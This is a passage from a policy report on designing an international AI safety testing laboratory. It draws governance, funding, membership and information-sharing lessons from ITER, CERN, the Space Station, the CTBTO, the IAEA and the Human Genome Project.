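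Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. If that continued, the best score would rise by about 56 points during a four-year founding, compared with about 15 during the 13 months that Britain needed.

Epoch scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A gain of 56 points is nearly three times the gap between them. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for another four years. The index also measures general ability, not danger, so a two-point gain could make a model much better at helping someone make a weapon even if an earlier 20-point gain had made no difference.

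A laboratory that opened four years late would start 56 points behind only if its staff carried out the founders' original plan. They could instead design tests for the models available on opening day. But they could not recover the four years of practice they had missed, or the chance to warn anyone about the models released in that time.

The founders could therefore do harm by making the treaty too precise. A treaty that lists the dangers to test for, assigns each to a member and specifies the computer would be out of date before the last parliament ratified it, and members would have to renegotiate it. ITER's members had a similar problem when they divided up the parts of an unfinished reactor. They could at least have waited for the engineers to finish the design, but the design of an AI laboratory will never be final because the models will keep changing. The treaty would have to settle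 who decides the research programme and leave the programme itself open.

Even in fusion, which moves more slowly than AI, delay has begun to threaten ITER's usefulness. At least 45 companies are trying to develop commercial fusion. In an industry survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, 89 per cent of companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of the 2030s, but ITER does not plan to start using deuterium-tritium fuel until 2039. The survey is weak evidence because companies have reason to be optimistic about their own products. However, the European Court of Auditors also lists competition from other fusion projects among the risks to ITER's relevance.

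### Which work would still be useful

Fixed sets of test questions would go out of date first. A test can distinguish two models only if at least one gets some answers wrong. If the founders commissioned a test on which the best models of the day scored 30 per cent, and the models available on opening day scored 99 per cent, the laboratory could hardly use it to judge which of the newer models was more capable. A list of one model's weaknesses would lose most of its value when the company replaced the model.

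Computers lose value more gradually. Leonardo, EuroHPC's Italian machine, opened in November 2022 with nearly 14,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, just as Nvidia was starting to ship the faster H100. Scientists still found Leonardo very useful. An AI laboratory could likewise run tests on older chips, though it would need more of them and might struggle with models designed for newer ones. It could avoid much of this problem by renting computers for the first few years.

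Research into methods can stay useful much longer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Five years later OpenAI used a version of this technique to train ChatGPT, which nobody had in mind when the work began. This is a famous success, though, and many other methods from 2017 are now useless. A laboratory that opened in 2030 could still do valuable long-term research if new models work enough like the old ones, but if designs change completely every few years, its research would go out of date almost as fast as its testing.

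The parts of a laboratory that are slow to set up would keep their value in either case. A secure building, testing software, staff with security clearance and standing agreements with companies would be as useful for the next model as for the last. The founders could start on most of these before a treaty came into force, as CERN's provisional council did with its accelerators.

If the laboratory gave every leading model some of the same tasks every year, it could show how quickly a dangerous ability was growing and whether a new safety method had slowed it. This record would become more valuable the longer it ran. The tasks would have to include some that no current model could do, or every model would soon get full marks. If testing starts late, the staff may not be able to fill in the missing years, because companies withdraw their old models.

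## Who would be in charge when members disagree, stop paying or leave?

A joint laboratory could open on time and still achieve little if nobody had the power to settle its members' disputes. ITER's first directors lacked that power. The director-general formally runs the project, but the seven domestic agencies hold the contracts for most of the reactor, and each answers to its own government.

### Why ITER's director could not give orders

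Iotti, the chairman of ITER's council, summarized the project for a physics meeting in 2015 in *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?* He wrote that the director-general was in theory responsible for everything but could not control the work of the domestic agencies. They had no effective way to arbitrate their disputes, and any one agency could block the director-general's decision. Iotti called the project "a loose collaboration of competing interests".

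An agency does not need a vote to block a decision, because the manufacturers take their instructions from it. The director can appeal to the council, but the agency's government has a seat there. Science (2014) reported that agencies sometimes bypassed the managers and used council delegates to put pressure on them. According to *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, prolonged exchanges over changes to the vacuum vessel cost ITER tens of millions of euros.

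The council could have overruled agencies more often than it did. ITER's treaty requires unanimity on the most important matters, including the budget and the choice of director, but it lets the council settle many others by a vote weighted by contributions. But an outside review in 2013 found that the council acted only when its members were unanimous, and that this had badly hurt the project's cost and schedule.

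Members probably did not vote because a government that lost a vote about a component only it was making could still delay the work. A better voting rule would therefore not have given the director much more power while the agencies held the contracts.

### The Madia review

ITER's treaty requires an outside assessment of its management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the one in 2013. His team's summary warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", as Physics Today reported. It made 11 recommendations, which included:

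- replacing the director-general, Osamu Motojima, sooner than planned
- cutting the number of senior managers
- drawing up a realistic schedule
- strengthening systems engineering, the work of making separately designed parts function together
- simplifying the bureaucracy
- aligning the interests of the central staff with those of the domestic agencies
- building a stronger culture of nuclear safety.

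The review's main criticisms agree with what people inside ITER were saying, and Motojima said he accepted all its recommendations, including one to replace him. These are reasons to trust the review even though its three reviewers, named in Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014), were all American, and American senators were already threatening to stop paying for ITER.

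According to GAO, staff had worked out schedules for the reactor that they thought were more realistic, but senior managers insisted on keeping the official one, and staff could not openly challenge it. Managers at a safety laboratory might likewise refuse to listen to warnings that an AI model is dangerous.

The council also tried to keep the review quiet by limiting its readership to a few senior managers and council members. Iotti told Science that the council feared that outsiders who did not know the ITER agreement would see the project as a major failure. The New Yorker published the executive summary anyway.

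The council did act on the advice. It received the review in November 2013 and called for a plan of action (ITER, 2013). The next month, in *Status Report of the ITER Project*, Motojima (2013) asked the council for "more authority and flexibility" to carry out the plan. At a special session in February 2014, the council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation (ITER, 2014). But it did not appoint a new director, Bernard Bigot, until March 2015, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Although the replacement was urgent, it came only about three months before Motojima's term would have ended that June.

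Little of the criticism was new, as an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in a 2011 review. Iotti said the difference in 2014 was the council's attitude. Pressure from the US Congress may explain part of that change, though nobody has shown how much.

Iotti thought ITER would have been in far better shape if it had started with a complete design, an experienced organisation, a cost estimate backed by industry and somebody in charge. He did not conclude that its form of government was wrong. As council chairman he had reason to defend the system, but ITER's performance later improved under the same treaty, which gives his view some support. A director whom the members trust can evidently do a lot without new legal powers, but it is risky to design a laboratory that works only under such a director.

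### A treaty share is not cash in hand

ITER's members have each promised to provide a fixed share of the reactor, but the money comes from national budgets. In the United States, Congress votes on it every year.

For the 2008 budget year, the US administration asked Congress for $160 million for ITER. Two months after ITER's treaty took effect, Congress provided about $11 million, none of it for building components. A supplement later in the year raised the total to only about $26 million, and American work on the reactor nearly stopped.

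Funding then recovered, from $80 million in 2011 to almost $200 million in 2014. But in April 2014 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funds the Department of Energy, threatened to delete the $150 million requested for the following year, telling a hearing that this might be a chance "to experience the power of the purse". According to AIP, she tried to end American involvement through that year's funding bill. Congress eventually provided the $150 million, but in 2017 it gave only $50 million, less than half of the government's request.

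Paying slowly can also raise a project's total cost. The Obama administration capped the American contribution at $225 million a year, which would have stretched the payments to 2033. Ned Sauthoff, head of the American ITER office, estimated that removing the cap could save up to $500 million, according to Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* (2014). That was about 13 per cent of his office's $3.9 billion estimate. ITER's council also let the United States postpone its cash payments so that each year's money could go to critical components. This was sensible for the reactor, but the central organisation had to wait for cash it needed for staff and assembly.

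Since October 2017, any ITER member except the European Union, the host, has been able to withdraw, but it would still owe all its components and cash for the construction phase, according to GAO. No member has tested this rule. It may deter a government from announcing that it is leaving, but a parliament could still refuse to fund the contributions.

The United States left ITER in 1999, when the partners were still designing the reactor and had little to lose beyond the design work. The remaining partners made the reactor smaller and cut its estimated cost to about $5 billion. The United States rejoined in 2003. A withdrawal during construction would do much more harm, because no other member would be making the missing parts.

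An AI laboratory would have fewer irreplaceable parts, but it could run out of money faster. Suppose it spends €100 million a year, including €50 million on salaries and €40 million on computing, and one member provides €40 million. If that member's parliament refuses to pay, the laboratory can keep its staff but has only €10 million for computing and everything else. ITER can store its magnets until funding resumes, but AI researchers without enough computing would find other jobs.

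A cash reserve equal to the largest member's annual payment would give the others a year to react if that member stopped paying. Capping each member's share would reduce the reserve needed but might also shrink the budget, because other governments would not automatically make up the difference.

A member might also keep paying but change its goals. The American AI safety institute opened in November 2023. By June 2025 a new administration had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and given it more work on competitiveness and national security. A joint laboratory would probably go through several such shifts in a decade, and a member that dislikes the research programme can use its annual payment to bargain for changes.

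### How four projects treated Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed what joint projects do when most members no longer want to work with another member. Four projects responded quite differently from one another.

| Project | Russia's position in 2022 | What the project still needed from Russia | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Full member, about 9% of construction | Many components | Kept Russia as a member |
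| CERN | Observer | Some money and equipment for an upgrade | Ended its cooperation agreement in November 2024 |
| FAIR | Second-largest partner | Magnets and other parts | Stopped cooperating and looked for other suppliers |
| European XFEL | Second-largest shareholder | Mainly its share of running costs | Suspended cooperation, but Russia kept its shares |

CERN had the easiest decision because Russia had never been a member, so its departure did not reduce CERN's core budget. The council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine and later let the cooperation agreement expire. Hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory, but CERN continued to work with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based near Moscow.

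The European XFEL is an X-ray laser near Hamburg. Russia had paid for about a quarter of its construction, and a Russian institute had made many of its magnets. But the Russian parts had been in place since the laser opened in 2017, so its managers could stop new projects with Russian institutes and keep the laser running.

FAIR, a particle accelerator in Darmstadt, was still under construction when the German government froze scientific cooperation with Russia. Russia had promised about 17 per cent of the original construction cost, mainly as equipment, so FAIR had to find new suppliers and reconsider which parts of the accelerator to build first. Germany agreed in 2023 to provide about €500 million more. Losing Russia cost less than that, because the money also had to cover inflation, the pandemic and earlier overruns.

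ITER's dependence on Russian parts, the usual explanation for Russia's continued membership, is only half of the reason, since FAIR depended on Russian parts too. Germany pays for most of FAIR and could decide to replace Russia's contribution. No government could do this at ITER. The ITER treaty lets a member leave but gives the others no way to expel it (Andersen 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). China and India are also members, and neither has joined the Western sanctions. When members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how the Union would end Russia's participation, the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that the Union could not exclude Russia (Leave Russia, *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*).

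If anything, ITER's cooperation with Russia has become closer. In June 2026 ITER's director-general signed an agreement in Saint Petersburg with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training young scientists (ITER, 2026). In early December the institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, said Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

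Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) reports that at the same conference Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said the project could not go on without Russia. If the expected Russian deliveries did not arrive, "we will stop". He also said that nobody else supplies what Russia supplies. That is true of how the members divided the work, but it doesn't mean that nobody else could make the parts. His examples included gyrotrons for heating the plasma, which Japan and Europe also make for ITER. Replacing Russia would probably take years and a lot of money, and Bécoulet, as a guest at a Russian conference, had little reason to dwell on the possibility.

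Keeping Russia in ITER also carries risks. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) calls ITER a sanctions exception that gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses. Russia's work on the reactor has also given it a superconductor industry, with a plant in Glazov that can make 30 tonnes a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Military uses would be a much greater concern at a laboratory that studied how AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

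### Expelling a member that owns the computers

Removing a member should be easier for an AI laboratory than for ITER, provided that the laboratory's founders write a rule for expulsion in advance. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, had such a rule and expelled Russia three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. The Council lost about 7 per cent of its budget, but no other country's contribution depended on a Russian-made part.

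Computers would be harder to replace than money but easier to replace than reactor parts. Suppose an expelled member had been supplying 30 per cent of the 100 million GPU hours a year that the European Future AI Initiative reportedly expects. Renting 30 million hours at an assumed €2 an hour would cost €60 million a year, more than a third of the average annual sum that the initiative's private partners have promised. This would strain the other members' budgets, but they could pay it, and the new machines might be available within weeks.

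The laboratory's files could be harder to replace. If the only copies of its test results and any secret test questions were on the expelled member's computer, that government could keep them and perhaps read them. Keeping copies in a second country would cheaply protect the laboratory from losing the files. The risk that the government could read them is a reason not to put the most sensitive work on a machine that one member controls.

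A rule that lets members expel one another can also be abused. A majority might threaten to expel a member over an unrelated trade dispute, and a government that fears this will be slower to put its best computers into the project. Requiring nearly all the other members to agree to an expulsion would reduce the danger. The member facing expulsion would have no vote, since it could otherwise help block the decision.

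### Who could outvote whom

Voting rules can have effects that are not obvious from their names. In a laboratory with five members, A might pay 40 per cent of the budget, B and C 20 per cent each, and D and E 10 per cent each.

| A decision needs | Who could block it |
|---|---|
| Every member's agreement | Any one member |
| Members paying at least two-thirds of the budget | A alone, or others who together pay more than a third |
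| Members paying more than half of the budget | A with any one other, or B and C with either D or E |
| A majority of members, with one vote each | Any three members |

The two-thirds rule gives A, and only A, a veto. If each member had one vote instead, B, D and E could approve a programme against the wishes of A and C, who pay 60 per cent of its cost. A would not accept this for long. Requiring both a majority of members and more than half of the money would stop either group from overruling the other, without giving any single member a veto.

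A slow decision rule would do more harm in everyday work than in decisions about the budget or new members, which come up perhaps a few times a year. If the council had to approve each test of a new model, and a company allowed two weeks for testing, one delegate could prevent the test by asking for more time to consult a minister. However, if the laboratory employs the staff who run the tests, its director would have an advantage over ITER's in being able to give them orders without going through a domestic agency.

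### A finding about a member's own company

The hardest case would be if the laboratory found something seriously wrong with a model from a member country's leading company. That country's government might fear for the company's sales, or for its own lead over a rival country. It could argue for delay on grounds that sounded reasonable, such as that the test might contain a mistake or that publication might show criminals what the model can do.

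The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offers a partial precedent. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, while scientists control the chapters it summarizes. In 2014 governments removed charts of emissions by countries' income group from one summary, but the charts stayed in the full report. An AI laboratory could likewise let governments negotiate recommendations while its scientists published the measurements.

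If a member could suppress measurements as well, the remaining reports would be misleading. Suppose the laboratory tests ten models and finds two dangerous. The members responsible for those two block publication, and the public sees eight reassuring reports. The laboratory could partly prevent this by announcing every test when it begins. The public could then see that a report was missing, and journalists could ask about it.

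### Why members might still need vetoes

The main argument for a veto is that some governments may not join without one. The United States and the Soviet Union would not have accepted the United Nations in 1945 without Security Council vetoes. The same two powers later started ITER. ITER's system has kept seven governments with bad relations building one machine together through a major war. A stricter treaty might have produced a better-managed project with fewer members.

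This argument is stronger for AI than for fusion, because a laboratory without the United States and China would have no authority over most of the leading models. A veto would also protect those countries from a biased majority. If 18 of 20 members had no leading AI company, they would lose little from a finding that restricted such a company, and some might welcome a setback for a foreign competitor.

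A blocked report would still have some value, because the government that blocked it would have read it and would be best placed to make the company fix the problem. If that government quietly ordered a fix, the public would lose information but not much safety. If it did nothing, the other members would have helped pay for a warning that nobody acted on.

Giving members a right to delay publication would address much of the legitimate concern. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A member could have a similar period to correct mistakes, have the company repair its model and ask for dangerous instructions to be removed. The director would then publish. Members could keep their vetoes over the laboratory's mandate and the size of their own payments.

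The United States or China might insist on a veto over the laboratory's findings. The founders would then have to weigh what the laboratory could learn with that country as a member against what the veto could stop it from publishing. A limited veto might be worth accepting for the first few years, when the laboratory has no reputation to bargain with, provided the veto expired unless the members renewed it. Even without a veto, a government could punish an unwelcome report by withholding its next payment, which is another reason to keep each member's share of the budget small.

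## What would governments keep from one another?

A government that cannot veto an embarrassing report can still withhold the information needed to write it. Members of joint projects keep four kinds of information from one another.

Military secrets are information a government has classified, such as the design of a nuclear weapon. Export-controlled technology may be sold freely at home, but a company needs a licence to send it abroad or explain it to a foreigner. Commercial property belongs to a firm, which expects payment for it. Findings that embarrass a member have no such legal protection, but governments try to keep them quiet, as ITER's council did with the Madia review.

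A laboratory's director would have to ask an intelligence agency for classified information, a licensing office for export-controlled technology, a company for trade secrets, and a minister for politically embarrassing findings. Money would often persuade the company but rarely the others. A single AI test could involve all four. For example, a company's export-controlled model might give a tester secret weapons information just after the company's government had called the model safe.

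### Who owns an invention at ITER

ITER's members wanted to learn from one another's engineers, but their companies wanted to protect what they already knew. As a compromise, an annex to the project's treaty separates background intellectual property, which a firm brings to the project, from generated intellectual property, which the firm creates while working on it (*Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2006).

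Suppose a firm makes a part for ITER using a welding method it patented years ago and a secret process for treating steel. While doing the work, it invents a new sensor.

| | What ITER's central organisation gets | What the other members get |
|---|---|---|
| New sensor | A free licence | A free licence for public fusion research, and the right to a licence for commercial fusion |
| Old patent, if ITER needs it | A free licence | A free licence for public fusion research |
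| Secret recipe, if ITER needs it | Free use to build, run and repair the reactor | The firm's best efforts to sell them a licence or the treated steel |

The firm can keep ownership of all three. The central organisation must keep the recipe confidential and pay compensation for any misuse. The licences continue even if a member leaves.

An AI company's model would be most like the secret recipe. Under a similar rule, the laboratory could use the model for its tests, but its members could not demand a copy. The sensor's rule would be harder to adapt. ITER's free licences cover only fusion research, and it is fairly easy to tell whether someone is building a fusion reactor. If an AI laboratory licensed a new method for safety research only, a company could secretly use it to make its models more capable.

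ITER's treaty does not require any member to transfer technology in breach of its own export laws. The partners in the International Space Station accepted a similar exception, and it caused them years of trouble.

### Export controls on the Space Station

The International Space Station combines equipment from the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada, so its engineers need to know how one another's parts work. Under the partners' agreement, reproduced in JAXA's *Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, each space agency hands over the technical data that both sides consider necessary. Agencies normally share data about interfaces and safety without restrictions. They can attach a notice to detailed designs limiting their use, with separate markings for export-controlled, commercial and classified material. They transfer classified material only if both sides agree.

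But national law takes priority, and American law treated much space technology as weaponry. Before sharing controlled information with a foreign engineer, an American contractor needed a Technical Assistance Agreement, which the US government had to approve and the foreign partner had to sign.

*Lessons Learned and Recommendations on International Participation from the International Space Station* (Jacobs and See, 2004) reports that NASA thought it had dealt with export policy at the start, but kept meeting unexpected obstacles. Japan's space agency accepted some of the agreements, while ESA refused others, which caused many delays. Commercial secrets caused similar trouble because some partners accepted the confidentiality rules but never made their own contractors accept them.

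By 2007 the agreements were hindering training for the first flight of a European cargo ship. André Farand, an export-control specialist at ESA, told SpaceNews that the agency had no such problems until 2004. Each American company wrote its own agreements, and some covered only the countries where ESA ran its station work. If ESA had signed one of these, its engineers in the Netherlands could not have discussed the data with a Spanish colleague or with headquarters in Paris. Some of ESA's contractors did sign and then could not talk to ESA. Changing an address in an agreement could take months.

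The restrictions did limited harm. NASA's civil servants were exempt from some of them, so they could do the training without the contractors, though less well. Farand knew of no major delivery that the dispute had substantially delayed. According to SpaceNews, other ESA officials said they had begun to favour European propulsion parts over cheaper American ones because the American rules made faults harder to diagnose.

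An AI laboratory could have the same problem with model weights. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, then dropped it in May before companies had to comply. A later government could bring it back. The laboratory's founders should therefore get a written exemption for its staff before signing anything. Jacobs and See recommend putting export officials on the negotiating team, so that the people who later interpret the rules will already have agreed to the terms.

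### A law aimed at one country

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in American spending laws, has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress renewed it in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. The text in GovInfo's Congressional Record allows an exception if NASA consults the FBI, certifies that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology, and tells Congress 30 days ahead. NASA used the exception in 2023 to let NASA-funded researchers apply for Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back.

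The restrictions have grown over time. In September 2025 NASA shut Chinese nationals out of its facilities and computer networks, even if they had valid American visas, according to RTHK's *Nasa blocks Chinese citizens from space programmes* (2025). In August 2026 the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the science programmes of the Hubble and James Webb telescopes, blocked users in China from its online computing platforms. STScI (2026) explains that the telescope data remain open to everyone and that the block depends on where people work, not their nationality. A Chinese astronomer in Paris can therefore use the platforms but may not be able to enter a NASA building.

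Enforcement has been patchy. In May 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China released *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, which identified hundreds of NASA-supported papers that may have broken the law. The committee exists to look for such problems, and the report does not prove the breaches. Still, a scientist who reads it might well decide that a Chinese co-author is not worth the risk.

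The law also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which works on AI. Without an exception or a new law, that office could not plan a laboratory run by the United States and China alone, such as the one Goldstein and Salib propose. The law would probably allow a laboratory with many members, because it bans only bilateral work. But Congress could widen the ban in any year's spending law.

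### Why the test-ban organisation can share its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna shares far more. Its 1996 treaty has not come into force, but a preparatory body already runs the monitoring system. All 187 countries that have signed the treaty belong to that body (CTBTO, 2025). The system has more than 300 stations and laboratories around the world, which record tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles to detect nuclear explosions.

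Every member of the CTBTO can see all its raw data and analysis. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, computers send out lists of possible events one, four and six hours after they happen, and analysts issue a checked version within two days. The organisation leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. According to CTBTO, outside researchers have to sign a contract and can publish their findings but not the raw data.

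This openness is possible partly because a record of tremors reveals little about the country that hosts the station. Many stations can detect the same explosion, so a government gains less by switching off its own. Because the organisation doesn't accuse anybody, members also have less reason to dispute its reports.

Even so, a member can withhold embarrassing data. On 8 August 2019 a weapon exploded at a Russian test site, killing five people. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that some of Russia's seven radioactivity detectors stopped sending data two days later, and that only two were still sending it by 13 August. Two more were working again by 20 August. Russian officials blamed network problems, but a deputy foreign minister also said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary". The timing is suspicious, though it does not prove that anyone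 switched the detectors off.

Shared data also can't settle every argument. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The monitoring system had recorded two very small tremors twelve seconds apart at the time, according to CTBTO (2026). But the system can reliably identify only explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to an earlier statement by CTBTO (2026). These tremors were far weaker, and an American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), a Chinese ambassador cited the organisation's first statement in China's defence.

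The data neither proved nor ruled out the accusation. An AI laboratory should expect governments and companies to use its reports in the same way. If its tests could miss a dangerous ability, the laboratory should state this prominently in the report, or a company will present "we found nothing" as proof of safety.

### What nuclear inspectors keep confidential

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles information in nearly the opposite way. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. To do this, they go inside working plants that hold many commercial and security secrets, and the agency promises to protect what they see. Countries can refuse individual inspectors, and under some agreements an operator can cover up sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still check for diversion.

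The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes its general conclusions and keeps most of the details from the public. If it finds a serious problem, its director reports to a board of 35 countries, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they probably would not have done so if inspectors could pass a plant's secrets to its competitors.

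Because of confidentiality, most governments have to rely on the agency's account of what happened inside a plant. Confidentiality also fails quite often, and newspapers have regularly obtained the board's restricted reports on Iran. An AI laboratory should assume that some of what it sends to a board of governments will become public.

Some material is too dangerous to show even to most inspectors. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2004, it handed over drawings of a nuclear bomb. Experts from nuclear-armed countries examined the drawings for the International Atomic Energy Agency before they went to the United States under seal.

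### Why genome scientists published every day

The Human Genome Project gave governments little reason to keep secrets from one another. In 1996, its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to put new human DNA sequences online, preferably within 24 hours, without first seeking patents or publishing a paper. The terms of this agreement became known as the Bermuda principles.

The scientists believed in openness, and researchers studying a small worm had already shown that sharing sequences early worked well. The main funders, the Wellcome Trust in Britain and two American government agencies, could also require laboratories to follow the principles. Germany had first planned to give its own companies a few months' head start with new sequences, but dropped the idea when the project's leaders objected.

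Celera, a company racing the Human Genome Project to sequence the genome first, used the project's public data while restricting access to its own results. The project accepted this because its purpose was to make the sequence available, and a competitor's use of it did the public no harm. But some of an AI laboratory's discoveries could harm the public if a competitor used them.

### What an AI laboratory would have to protect

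The best way to decide what an AI laboratory can share is to ask who would gain if a particular piece of information spread.

| Information | Who would gain | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Anyone who tests models | Almost nobody |
| Secret test questions | A company that trained its model on them | Everyone who relies on the scores |
| Ways to bring out a model's full ability | Testers, and anyone who wants a stronger model | Whoever is ahead |
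| A model's overall danger rating | Governments and customers | The company, if the rating is bad |
| A dangerous answer in full | A few researchers, and criminals | The possible victims |
| Threat intelligence | Defenders, but also attackers who learn that somebody is watching | The agency whose source it exposes |
| Model weights | Anyone who could not train such a model | The company, and perhaps everyone |

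The laboratory can publish its testing software, as Britain's AI safety institute did with Inspect, but should keep many of its test questions secret. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a score. The laboratory could reduce this problem by publishing questions when it retires them and letting a second team rerun some of the current ones.

Results on dangerous capabilities are easier to share if the laboratory separates the conclusion from the evidence. A health minister may need to know that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but doesn't need the instructions. Criminals could use even a bare rating to choose a model, which is one more reason to allow a delay before publication. A delay protects people much less if anybody can already download the model, because the company can't fix copies that have been downloaded.

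Threat intelligence, meaning information about who is misusing AI and how, would be the hardest for the laboratory to get. Suppose an informant tells an intelligence agency that a gang is using a certain model to attack hospitals. Telling the laboratory could protect other hospitals but also expose the informant. Agencies usually share such reports on condition that the recipient asks permission before passing them on. A laboratory with twenty members could accept that condition, but it would then have information it could not share with most of the governments that fund it.

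The laboratory should avoid holding model weights wherever it can. Unlike leaked test questions, which a company can replace, leaked weights can't be recalled. Researchers who need more than query access could visit the company's secure site.

Classification law could also limit what members share. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even at a private company. If a tester abroad got a good bomb design out of an American model, the laboratory's American members might not be allowed to discuss it with the others. Biological and cyber research has no such automatic rule. Officials decide case by case what to classify, so two members could easily disagree about the same test.

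Governments can contribute to AI safety work without revealing their secrets. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. It later gave the company a list of warning signs that staff were allowed to see, while keeping the secrets to itself. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, and offered the approach to other developers in 2025.

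### What rivals could work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks of cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage. The table shows how these risks could arise in the four areas of research the paper covers.

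| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | A partner builds in a hidden way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries push for standards that suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared computing cluster | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build something harmful |
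| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas. Verifiers often need to confirm only what both sides already claim to know, and developers can reduce the risk of a hidden flaw by publishing the code and paying people to find mistakes. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions to compare ways of checking a treaty limit, without having to exchange bomb designs.

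Evaluations are riskier to share because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A trick like that is as useful to a developer as to a tester. A precise measure of a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to build a model with that ability.

This is awkward for a joint laboratory, since evaluations and shared computers would be much of its reason to exist. But Bucknall and colleagues see much less risk in some evaluation work, such as testing whether models produce false or biased content or studying what makes a test reliable, and they don't recommend avoiding the riskier areas altogether. Their ranking rests on argument and examples, not on a record of what happened when rivals tried each kind of work. It also concerns rivals, and allies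 can do more, as the British and American institutes showed by testing an OpenAI model together in 2024.

### Too open or too closed

A laboratory could fail by spreading dangerous knowledge, or by protecting it so carefully that its researchers could study only harmless questions. More members could make both failures more likely.

Suppose the laboratory needs every member's consent to share a piece of information, and each member refuses 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each member with access has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something serious in any year. If the members act independently:

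| Members with access | Chance that all agree to share an item | Chance of a serious leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 22% |
| 20 | 36% | 63% |

These percentages are invented, and real governments would not act independently. They would tend to object to the same few topics, so more than 36 per cent of items would probably get through, but the topics they objected to would be the ones that most needed studying.

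Excessive secrecy is a more likely failure than a leak, even though a leak could do far more harm and can't be undone, while the laboratory can relax an excessive restriction later. An official who approves a leak-prone project may lose their job, but nobody gets blamed for a discovery that researchers never had the chance to make. On the Space Station and at NASA, restrictions tightened years after cooperation began.

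The laboratory could study some dangerous questions using harmless substitutes. For example, to test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers can ask volunteers to grow a safe microbe instead of a deadly one. This tests general skills well but can miss whatever makes the deadly microbe harder to grow. To cover those difficulties, the laboratory could have a few specialists with security clearance run the test in a member's existing secure facility and report only the model's rating. A laboratory that did neither could spend years producing respectable work on bias and reliability while companies and intelligence agencies studied the most serious dangers without it.

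### Should some members see more than others?

Limiting sensitive work to an inner group of members would reduce both problems. In the example above, reducing access from twenty members to five would cut the chance of a serious leak by about two-thirds and double the chance of agreement. The handling of the Libyan drawings is a precedent, because the inspectors who saw them came from countries that already knew how to make a bomb.

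That precedent worked because seeing the drawings gave those countries no new power. An inner group in an AI laboratory might learn how to get better performance from a model, or discover a weakness in widely used software. Its members could protect their own hospitals and banks first, and their intelligence agencies could use the weakness against other countries, including the laboratory's outer members.

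The outer members would also have to believe reports they could not check. When the United States accused China over the 2020 tremors, any member of the test-ban organisation could examine the same recordings. If the AI laboratory's inner group declared a Chinese model dangerous and an American one safe, governments outside the group would have only its word. China would be especially likely to reject the finding if the group consisted of American allies. Outer members might also reasonably ask why they were paying for the laboratory.

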